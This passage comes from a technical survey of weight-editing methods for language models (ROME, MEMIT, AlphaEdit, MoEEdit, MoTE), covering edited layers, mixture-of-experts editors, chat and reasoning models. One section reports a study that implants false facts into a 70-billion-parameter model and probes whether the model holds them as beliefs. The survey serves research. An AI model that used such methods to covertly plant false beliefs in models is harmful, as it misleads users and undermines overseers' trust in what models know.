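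Attention in the first few layers mattered more at the subject's last token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may store more of the facts in these models. They also suggest that a model with fewer layers may have to combine the words of a name within a layer or two, which would concentrate attention's effect there. In GPT-NeoX, restoring states before the subject's last token made the right answer less likely, though it had made little difference in the smaller models.

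ROME's scores on CounterFact also changed with size.

| Model | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood before editing | Neighbourhood after editing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 96.4 | 74.9 | 71.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 96.3 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 88.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | 99.1 | 83.0 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

The combined score rises with model size, but within the GPT-2 family this is almost entirely because the larger models were already more accurate on the neighbouring subjects before the edit. The edit itself lowers the neighbourhood score by 2.3 to 4.1 points, with the largest drop in the largest model.

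### The layers that people edit

The next table lists layers from published settings and sweeps. All layers are counted from 0, so Hase and colleagues' layer 6 in GPT-J appears as layer 5. Depth is the share of the model's layers up to and including the edited one. The last two rows come from *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a method for mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Layers | Method | Edited layer | Depth | Basis for the choice |
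|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | ROME | 18 | 40% | average trace |
| GPT-J | 28 | ROME | 5 | 21% | usual setting |
| GPT-J | 28 | MEMIT | 3–8 | 14–32% | average trace |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | several | 5 | 19% | earlier recommendation |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MEMIT in one layer | 1 | 6% | sweep |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | r-ROME | 4 or 10 | 16% or 34% | sweeps on two datasets |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | ROME, MEMIT in one layer | 1 | 6% | sweep |
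| Gemma3-12B | 48 | r-ROME | 18 or 35 | 40% or 75% | sweeps on two datasets |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | MoEEdit | 5 | 25% | published setting |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | MoEEdit | 3–7 | 8–17% | published setting |

Neither the layer number nor the relative depth carries over from one model to the next. In an 80-layer model such as Llama 3 70B, the relative depths in the table would correspond to layers ranging from 4 to 59. The choice of layer also depends on the editing method. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B for comparison, they changed layer 30, far above the layers that MoEEdit changes in the same model.

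In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested every layer of Llama 3 8B because traces predict editing success poorly. They made 1,000 separate edits from CounterFact at each of the 32 layers and compared the combined scores. Layer 1 came out best. ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 98.1% on paraphrases and 85.7% on neighbouring facts at that layer, and MEMIT's scores were almost identical. Layer 1 was also best in Llama 2 7B, for which earlier work had recommended layer 5.

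Datta and colleagues found different layers to be best for Llama 2 than Yoon and colleagues did, but the disagreement is smaller than it appears. In Datta and colleagues' CounterFact results, layer 2 nearly matched the best layer, layer 4. Layers 2 and 3 were also best at leaving other facts unchanged, which helps the lowest layers on a combined score like Yoon and colleagues'. Many early layers of Llama 2 seem to work about equally well, so small differences in scoring determine which one ranks first.

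An edit as low as layer 1 may also change the model's answers about other subjects whose names end in the same token. By that layer, only two rounds of attention have brought information from the rest of the name to its last token, so the key for "Space Needle" may still resemble the key for "Cleopatra's Needle". CounterFact would rarely reveal this problem, because its neighbouring subjects share the old answer and not the last token. Tests of edits to very early layers should therefore include some names with the same ending as the edited subject.

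Yoon and colleagues also wrote 4,096 facts into layer 1 of Llama 3 in batches of various sizes, and batches of 1,024 worked best overall. A single batch of 4,096 had lower efficacy and paraphrase scores, though it preserved neighbouring facts better. This seems to contradict the advice to write all facts at once, but they tuned MEMIT's λ on batches of 1,024, which gives that size an advantage. Their tuning results for the two smallest values of λ also match the single-edit scores to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.

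Editing one early layer may not be enough, according to Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*. They ran 10,000 prompts through the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and converted the residual stream after each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, as if the model had ended there. They tracked how the original answer and the answer an edit would insert ranked from layer to layer.

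- In the low layers, at the subject's last token, the original answer climbed the ranking while the new one barely moved.
- In the middle layers, at the prompt's last token, both answers climbed. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that attention fetches every answer that suits the relation.
- In the layers above, the original answer rose a little further and the new one fell back.

Shi and colleagues therefore edit MLPs in both low and high layers. They report the best scores in every setting they tried, with up to 10,000 edits in GPT-J and LLaMA. These scores support the design better than the trace does. The high layers of an unedited model would not be expected to favour a false answer, but they might do so without being edited themselves once an edit has inserted that answer in lower layers. Holmov and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 3.2, where a ROME edit sharply raised the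 contributions of later attention layers to the new object.

### Keys in a gated MLP

In the gated MLPs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the key is still the vector that enters the down-projection. If u is the normalized vector that enters the MLP, then

k = σ(W_gate u) ⊙ (W_up u)

Here σ is a smooth nonlinear function, SiLU in Llama and Qwen and GELU in Gemma. Each coordinate of the key is the product of the gate branch's value after σ and the up-projection's value. If these values are (2, 0.1, 1.5) and (1, −3, −2) for three coordinates, the key is (2, −0.3, −3). Each branch has the same number of coordinates as the key, so code that records only one branch will run without an error but store the fact under a key that the model never produces. Recording the input of the down-projection avoids this mistake.

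ROME's formula needs no change for gated MLPs, because its derivation does not require keys to be positive. The coordinates of a key in a gated MLP can be large with either sign, whereas in GPT-2 the nonlinearity is the last step in computing the key and keeps every coordinate above about −0.2.

The Llama 3 results suggest that gated keys separate subjects about as well as the older ungated keys. ROME's neighbourhood score at layer 1 was 85.7%, compared with 89.3% for an unedited Llama 3 8B on a different sample. This loss of about 4 points is close to the loss in GPT-J.

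### Attention or MLPs in Qwen

ROME edits an MLP because researchers located factual recall there by tracing GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in other model families. They examined 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, including GPT, Llama and Qwen models and versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained further. Their main results come from four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact statements that it completed correctly and applied three tests at the subject's last token.

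The first test used ordinary causal tracing and restored attention and MLP outputs separately. Early MLPs had the strongest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, while early attention layers stood out in Qwen2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it.

The next test, severing, restores a state but holds one attention or MLP output at its corrupted value. If the restored state then loses its effect, the effect must have depended on that output. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each model's effects were most concentrated.

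| Model | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention's role, because information blocked in one attention layer can reach the same position through another.

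Choe and colleagues therefore added a knockout test, which sets the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. They measured what share of the 50 most likely next tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLPs sharply reduced this share in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. Knocking out early attention also sharply reduced it in the two Qwen-based models. They conclude that Qwen stores a substantial part of its facts in early attention layers, and that editing methods should target attention more than MLPs in Qwen models.

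Another explanation that fits all three tests is that early attention only gathers the words of the name, so that the MLPs above can recall facts about it. When noise hides the Space Needle, a clean attention output at "Needle" restores information about which needle the prompt names. Knocking out early attention leaves the model with only "Needle", so it produces fewer words about the landmark, wherever it stores the facts. This would also explain the large losses after severing an MLP.

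The difference between families is also inconsistent. Llama 3.2 3B behaved like Qwen in the knockout test, GPT-2 Large showed a strong early attention effect in its traces, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues consider differences in model design and in how tokenizers split subjects as possible causes, but leave the question open.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses causal tracing to compare Llama 3 8B with LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size and depth, and Qwen2.5 7B with Dream, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen2.5's weights. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks after the prompt and fills in a few at each step, usually the ones it is most confident about, using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. In all four models, the main early effect was in the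 MLPs of early to middle layers at the subject's last token. Qwen2.5 and Dream also had a secondary early effect in attention.

Both studies therefore find early attention effects in Qwen2.5 and disagree about their importance. The following differences could explain this:

- The models differ in size and training. Choe and colleagues' main Qwen model has 1.5 billion parameters, while the diffusion study used an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion. In their traces of other Qwen sizes, Choe and colleagues also found that attention and MLPs both contributed.
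- Choe and colleagues describe restoring a module at one layer, whereas the diffusion study restored several neighbouring layers together. The number of layers restored changes both the height and the position of a peak.
- Choe and colleagues averaged the gain in probability. The diffusion study first divided each fact's gain by the probability that the noise had removed, so facts with a small loss count as much as facts with a large one.

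Choe and colleagues advise editing attention, but their three tests measure recall and involve no weight edits, so the advice remains untested. For someone who wants to edit Qwen, the success of MLP edits in that model matters more than these recall results. MEMIT succeeded on 93% to 95% of edit prompts in Dream, and in Ye and colleagues' multi-hop tests, ROME did as well in Qwen3.5-9B as in Mistral 7B.

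The one direct comparison here comes from GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights of layer 33, where attention had its strongest effect, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The fine-tuned model repeated the new fact after the edit prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described a symbol of France, while the model edited with ROME described a symbol of Rome. Layer 33 retrieves facts late in the network, so this failure is weak evidence about early attention in Qwen.

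If early attention gathers the name, an MLP edit should come after that attention. In Qwen2.5 1.5B the attention effect was concentrated around the fourth layer, so a layer sweep in a Qwen model should include the layers just above it.

### Longer answers in diffusion models

The diffusion study also tested where edits work best by using MEMIT to write 500 CounterFact facts in one batch, at four token positions and over different ranges of layers. In both diffusion models, edits worked best at the subject's last token, fairly well at its first token, and badly after the subject. The best results came from early to middle layers, which overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly, so the study chose its layers by direct testing.

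These edits work well for one-token answers but become less reliable as answers get longer, much more so than in ordinary models. Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle to "San Francisco", which takes two tokens. The search for a value starts with both tokens blank and makes each of them likely. During generation, the model may fill in "Francisco" first. It then has to predict "San" with "Francisco" already in place, which the search never covered. ROME's search in an ordinary model avoids this problem because it scores each token after the correct earlier ones, in the order the model will write them.

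The weakness is hard to see on CounterFact because 98% of its new answers are a single token with LLaDA's tokenizer, compared with 17% in KAMEL, a dataset with longer answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* proposes including partly completed answers in the search for the value, which restored much of the lost performance. For a new architecture, then, the search should give the model the same inputs it will receive when it generates the answer.

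### Tracing recall to experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, an editing method has to choose experts as well as a layer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced recall to individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. For each fact, they measured the model's raw score for the true answer minus its raw score for a false one. They added noise to the subject and then restored the combined output of one layer's experts at the prompt's last token.

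They used 128 facts per model to choose the layer with the largest recovery. At that layer, they considered only experts active for at least half of these facts, and chose the one whose contribution restored the most. To isolate an expert's contribution, they compared the layer's output with and without that expert, leaving the router's choices unchanged. They then tested the chosen layer and expert on 128 other facts.

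| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Recovery from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Recovery from that expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Advantage over other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 alone accounted for about half of the layer's recovery. Its contribution was specific to the fact, since the recovery disappeared (−0.032) when Lu and colleagues inserted the expert's contribution from a different fact. But restoring this expert never made the true answer the model's top prediction, and for a typical fact one or two other active experts restored more.

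In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active expert. Restoring both active experts reproduced the layer's effect and beat restoring randomly chosen pairs by 0.303 on average, so the relevant contribution came from the pair. One might have expected the opposite result, since Qwen3 activates eight experts per token and Mixtral only two. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 smaller experts may have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight, but the two models differ in too many other ways to confirm this by comparing them.

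The experiment shows that tracing a whole layer can succeed without identifying a single expert, but a ROME user cannot rely on these results to choose which expert to edit. Lu and colleagues restored outputs at the prompt's last token, just before the model answers, while ROME edits at the subject's last token. Layer 44 is also near the end of Qwen3, whereas Gu and colleagues edit layers 3 to 7 of the same model.

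### Why one fact can need several edits

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of its active experts. If g_n is the router's weight for expert n, k_n the key inside that expert and W_n its down-projection, the layer returns

v = Σ g_n W_n k_n

Every active expert computes a different key from the same input, because each has its own gate and up-projection. To change the layer's output by r, an editor could change one expert or divide the work among all the active ones. The smallest total change, measured by the sum of squared weight changes, is

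Δ_n = r (g_n k_n)ᵀ / Σ g_m² ‖k_m‖²

In a mixture-of-experts model, the edit is a rank-one update to each active expert. The updates share the same column vector, and each one's row vector is that expert's key scaled by its router weight. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates eight experts per token, so editing one fact in one layer takes up to eight rank-one updates.

Suppose two experts are active with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and both keys have length 1. The denominator is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the first expert supplies 69% of the change and the second 31%. If a rewording of the prompt replaces the second expert with a third and changes nothing else, the edit keeps 69% of its strength. If the rewording replaces the first expert instead, the edit keeps 31%. An edit made only in the first expert would keep its full strength in the first case and lose all of it in the second. Spreading the edit makes complete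 failure less likely, but the edit loses part of its strength in more cases.

An edit can also change routing in later layers. Routing in the edited layer stays the same because the edit does not change the input to that layer's router. Later routers receive an altered residual stream and may send the token to different experts, which produce different outputs. Small side effects can grow this way, even for facts the edit should not touch.

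In models with a shared expert, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary ROME edit to that expert would not depend on which experts the router chooses in that layer. This looks worth trying, although the editing methods described next change only the routed experts.

### Editors for mixture-of-experts models

MoEEdit extends MEMIT's least-squares problem to all the experts of a layer at once. Solving it directly is impractical. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer with keys of 768 coordinates each, so the matrix to invert would have 98,304 rows and columns and take up almost 39 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Gu and colleagues instead solve for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, going through the experts in random order several times. Each step only requires inverting a 768-by-768 matrix.

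To limit side effects, MoEEdit restricts each expert's update to directions that the expert's ordinary keys hardly use, as AlphaEdit does for a single matrix. Gu and colleagues estimate these directions from 100,000 samples. If a sample means one token, the average expert in Qwen3 receives about 6,250 of them, because the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. An expert picked a tenth as often would receive about 625, fewer than the 768 dimensions of its keys. Some directions would then look unused only because the sample was too small. Experts that handle rare topics may need a larger sample or one chosen to activate them.

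Gu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 50, then measured how much routing changed. For each later layer, they divided the number of experts active both before and after editing by the number active at either time. MoEEdit scored 87% to 90%, meaning about 7.5 of the 8 active experts stayed the same. Without the restriction on directions, it scored about 73%, or 6.8 experts. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 24% to 31%, or three to four experts.

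Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, present a faster method called MoTE. A standard identity in linear algebra replaces the huge matrix with one that has a single row and column for each fact in the batch. If the columns of Ψ are the stacked, weighted keys of the new facts and the columns of R are the changes wanted for them, the update is

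Δ = R (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ Ψᵀ

For a batch of 50 facts, this requires inverting only a 50-by-50 matrix. To save more time, MoTE computes the solution once, at the last edited layer, and applies scaled versions of it to the layers below. It also restricts each update to patterns common to the experts' original weights, on the assumption that experts trained together share much of their structure.

Maksimov and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 CounterFact edits. The times leave out the search for value vectors.

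| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Unedited | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 | 469 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoTE | 94.6 | 37.6 | 81.9 | 89 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unedited | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 477 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 77 s |
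| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Unedited | 15.1 | 16.4 | 85.9 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 717 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 113 s |

MoTE is five to six times faster, but its paraphrase score is 10 points lower in the largest model. Saving ten minutes per 1,000 edits rarely justifies that loss. When Maksimov and colleagues kept the shortcut across layers but dropped the restriction to shared patterns, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a paraphrase score of 69.7% and a neighbourhood score of 83.7%. The restriction therefore makes edits generalize better but protects other facts less well.

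Results depend more on the model than on which of these two methods is used. Both almost always change GPT-OSS-20B's answer to the edit prompt but fail on most paraphrases. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on paraphrases, at 58.4%, but preserved far fewer neighbouring facts. Neither group explains why GPT-OSS is so different from Qwen3. Part of the reason may be that MoEEdit changes only one layer of GPT-OSS but five of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

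Gu and colleagues report higher scores for MoEEdit in Qwen3-30B-A3B than Maksimov and colleagues do, at 99.3% for efficacy and 94.1% for paraphrases. Maksimov and colleagues used a later release of the model, which could explain the difference. But their fine-tuning scores match those in the earlier paper to two decimal places, so they probably copied these instead of running the tests again. Neither paper reports results for ROME or MEMIT when editing only the most active expert, so the benefit of spreading an edit over several experts remains unmeasured.

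### Evidence above 20 billion parameters

Very few results exist for models with more than 20 billion parameters. MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts in one update to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. The two larger Qwen models in the table above exceed that size, and the next section describes an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model.

The Qwen results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about large dense models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. The keys in its experts are about an eighth as long as those in GPT-2 XL, while the keys in Llama 3 70B are more than four times as long as GPT-2 XL's.

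## Editing instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on models trained only to continue text. Most models now also go through post-training, which teaches them to follow requests, hold a conversation and, in reasoning models, work through a problem in writing before answering. Post-training could make edits fail by moving where recall happens. Even if recall stays in the same place, post-training could change the text that surrounds a fact or make the model more likely to reject a fact that conflicts with the rest of its knowledge.

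### Where recall happens after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies, usually the first stage of post-training), and the fully instruction-tuned model.

Each test paired a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues ran the false statement many times, each time replacing one residual-stream state with the matching state from the true statement, and measured

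effect = log (P(TRUE) / P(FALSE))

A high value shows that the replaced state carries information the model uses to judge the statement.

In every version, the states that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. For Llama, the maps of effects in the base and instruction-tuned models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets, which contained between 25 and 487 pairs. Mistral gave similar results. The result also held on one dataset that Du and colleagues drew from the fine-tuning data.

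These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Before comparing two maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten steps. Large areas of shared zeros can raise a correlation, and the biggest difference at a single position still reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also measures recognition more than recall, because the object is already in the prompt. Replacing whole residual-stream states also doesn't separate the effects of MLPs from those of attention. The layers that work in a base model are therefore a sensible starting point for a sweep in its instruction-tuned version, but the sweep is still needed.

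Du and colleagues also moved states between the two versions. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. A value vector found in a base model might therefore still work after post-training, while the reverse is less likely. It is safest to compute the key, the value and the key covariance in the exact version being edited.

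### What a chat template changes

A chat model receives every message inside a template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply begins. The template often starts with a system prompt containing standing instructions. ROME's published procedure doesn't include a chat template or a system prompt.

The template matters because ROME stores the fact under a key typical of ordinary prose. In a chat, "Space Needle" follows a system prompt, several special tokens and perhaps some earlier turns, so its key may differ. Using the key from a real conversation as k in the fraction from the side-effects formula gives the share of the edit that still takes effect there. An editor can compute this share for a few dozen typical conversations before changing any weights. If it is well below 1, including the template in some of ROME's prefixes should raise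 it. Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that the loss is often modest, since putting task instructions before the question lowered ROME's score by only about 5 points in Llama 3 8B.

The template also keeps the subject out of the first position in the input, where most of the disabling edits occurred. Consistent keys are still necessary, because editing code may compute the bare key from a prompt without the template.

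Chat models also begin their answers differently from base models. ROME searches for a value that makes "Paris" likely immediately after the edit prompt, but a chat model asked where the Space Needle is will often begin its reply with "The Space Needle is located in". If an editor puts the question in the chat template and searches for a value that makes "Paris" the first token of the reply, the value also has to suppress this opening, so it must be stronger than the change of fact requires. It would be better to include the opening words of the reply in the prompt, so that the search only has to replace "Seattle" with "Paris". The subject then appears in both the question and the reply, and the search should insert the trial value at both places because the edited matrix will act at both.

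Finally, chat replies are long, which gives the old fact more chances to reappear. An edit stored under the key for "Space Needle" has little effect when the model writes about the 1962 World's Fair. The model could place the tower in Paris in its first sentence and then add that it opened for the fair in Seattle. Such contradictions may account for part of the loss that Yang and colleagues measured when they let the model end its own replies.

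### A test at 70 billion parameters

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests AlphaEdit in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model more than ten times the size of GPT-J. The paper studies belief depth, its term for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in training.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Nine were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The other ten concerned recent events, half from before the model's knowledge cutoff and half from after. Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The description specified some consequences that the false statement alone would leave open.

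Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting the facts:

- For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model, and they kept the most effective one.
- For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a one-sentence claim. Claude 4 Sonnet then rewrote the claim as a subject with an old and a new object. For example, the optimal temperature for baking a cake changed from 350°F to 450°F.
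- For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that supported the false fact. They trained Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web texts. The training used LoRA, which learns a low-rank change to the weights.

The first tests used tasks that the fact should affect indirectly. After the cake edit, for example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature-related safety in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues excluded ambiguous answers. The prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the false fact, although less reliably when it was egregious. The model edited with AlphaEdit generally did not, and it had often picked up only one aspect of the fact.

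Further tests examined whether the model would keep to the false fact when challenged. In one, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In others, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, or defend its answer over four turns against Claude 4 Sonnet. The fine-tuned model usually kept to the false fact unless the fact was egregious, while the prompted and edited models often abandoned it.

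One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. When warned about false training, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied that voters had defeated the amendment and gave its real name, which the false description had altered. The model evidently still retained the original fact in some detail, which is consistent with such edits masking facts rather than erasing them.

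Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to separate true general statements from false ones. When a fact had been implanted by prompting or fine-tuning, the probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, except in the most egregious cases. A stricter probe, trained on implanted facts in Llama 3.1 8B, could still identify most of the false ones. The exceptions were among the most plausible facts implanted by fine-tuning, namely all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Even a successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a fact, since the probe may detect some other trace of the training.

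### How far the AlphaEdit result reaches

Slocum and colleagues tried hard to get AlphaEdit to work, and found that it did best with short subjects and objects placed close together, and just enough context for each claim to make sense on its own. The model could not connect claims that had too little context, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%". With too much context, the representation at the subject's last token also encoded the surrounding words, so the edit attached the new object to the whole phrase. Editing with many rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

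The test was still hard for a method that writes triples. A description of one event produces many claims about the same subject, which conflict in the same way as edits to the Space Needle's location and architect. The main tests also score the whole fact rather than each claim, so they can't fully distinguish a failure to store the claims from a failure to combine them.

Slocum and colleagues may also have used a nonstandard implementation of AlphaEdit. They describe it as using causal tracing to find the layer that holds the existing fact, and taking the new object's representation from the activations at the object's last token. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work, and AlphaEdit normally finds its values by gradient descent, as MEMIT does. If the description is literal and not simplified, these settings may have put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage.

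The experiment is therefore good evidence that a list of separate edits, made in this way, does not give a 70-billion-parameter model a coherent new account of an event. It is much weaker evidence about editing a single, well-chosen triple. The experiment also did not include ROME.

They normally used LoRA updates of rank 64, but they also tested rank one. The rank-one updates did much worse after one pass through the documents, but implanted the facts strongly after ten. This makes it unlikely that low rank alone keeps edits shallow, although a rank-one LoRA update is not equivalent to a ROME edit, because LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

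The training text may matter more. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. ROME optimizes its value vector on one sentence preceded by random prefixes, so its text has almost no variety. An obvious experiment is to optimize the vector on varied questions and documents, although one vector might not be able to fit them all.

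Fine-tuning on documents has its own drawbacks. Each fact required about 20 million tokens of documents, which cost about $80 to generate with the model used most often. The trained model also tended to bring up the fact in distantly related conversations, much like the "loud facts" that ROME produces. Adding web texts to the training data and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

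### Editing a reasoning model

Few editing experiments have used reasoning models. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the original experiments for 12 editing methods. None included a reasoning model, and only one let the model generate its answers freely.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a largely overlapping team, did both. It covers Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with further checks on Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-14B. The models generated answers without teacher forcing, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether the answers had the expected meaning.

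The next table gives the results for the DeepSeek model on zsRE. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) stores new facts as text, searches for those relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Edits | Edit question | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Consequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.47 |
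| ROME | single | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 24.75 |
| ROME | in sequence | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit | single | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 | 22.35 |
| AlphaEdit | in sequence | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.16 |
| SCR | single | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 | 41.9 | 56.59 |
| SCR | in sequence | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.19 |

The unedited model scores only 15.5 on unrelated questions, so the test must compare answers with the dataset's answers rather than with the model's own earlier ones. A method that changed nothing would score 15.5 on those questions, which lowers every average. The scores for edit questions and rewordings are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test facts, so differences of a few points mean little.

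ROME's collapse under sequential editing is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Ren and colleagues list ROME, not a version with consistent keys, among their methods, so the inconsistent keys in the original code may have contributed. Single ROME edits also reduced the score on unrelated questions from 15.5 to 3.0, whereas in GPT-J and the GPT-2 models they lowered scores on neighbouring facts by only a few points. Either this reasoning model is much more fragile or ROME's settings were poorly suited to it.

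When edits were made in sequence, AlphaEdit averaged 35.48 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 24.16 on the DeepSeek model. Almost all the difference comes from the edit questions (69.5 against 46.0) and their rewordings (55.5 against 35.0). Scores on questions about consequences and on unrelated questions were below 9 for both models. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may store knowledge in a more distributed way and depend more on distant context, but the comparison doesn't test this. They also report that AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings and to the model, which could explain part of the gap.

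In their case studies, an edit could make the correct next token likely, yet the model's written reasoning often returned to the outdated fact and undermined the new answer. In other cases, the model invented a plausible explanation to make its reasoning consistent, or drifted away from the question.

One explanation is that the edit acts directly only when the subject's name appears, as it does in a long chat reply. A reasoning trace about the Space Needle might discuss its architects and the Seattle skyline before reaching a conclusion, and these associations still lead to Seattle rather than the edited location. However, written reasoning helped in Ye and colleagues' multi-hop tests, so its effect probably depends on whether the trace names the edited subject or relies on related facts instead.

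The order of statements may matter too. When Slocum and colleagues implanted facts in Qwen3-32B by fine-tuning, the model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. If edited models behave the same way, an old fact that appears early in a trace would be hard to displace.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the DeepSeek model could still reason about other subjects, using mathematics problems and other benchmarks. Ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy by 2.74 points, and 100 lowered it to nearly zero. AlphaEdit kept accuracy near the original level even after 100 edits. But AlphaEdit did much worse on ELKEN, a dataset in which each edit describes an event with several related facts, than it did on single facts. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' results for multi-part facts.

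### Do weak directions explain the damage?

Ren and colleagues also propose a reason why a small edit might do widespread damage. They collect a layer's MLP outputs for n texts, centre them, and use singular value decomposition to find independent directions of variation. In direction k, the outputs have a typical size of σ_k/√n, where σ_k is the singular value. If an edit changes the output by c_k in that direction, the relative change is

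R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

Suppose the outputs typically have a size of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An edit that adds 0.1 in both changes the first by 1% and the second by 1,000%. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the largest singular value is about 128 million times the smallest, so some directions are extremely weak. If repeated edits all push the same way, R_k grows in proportion to their number. In practice the directions also shift, which Ren and colleagues expect to worsen the problem.

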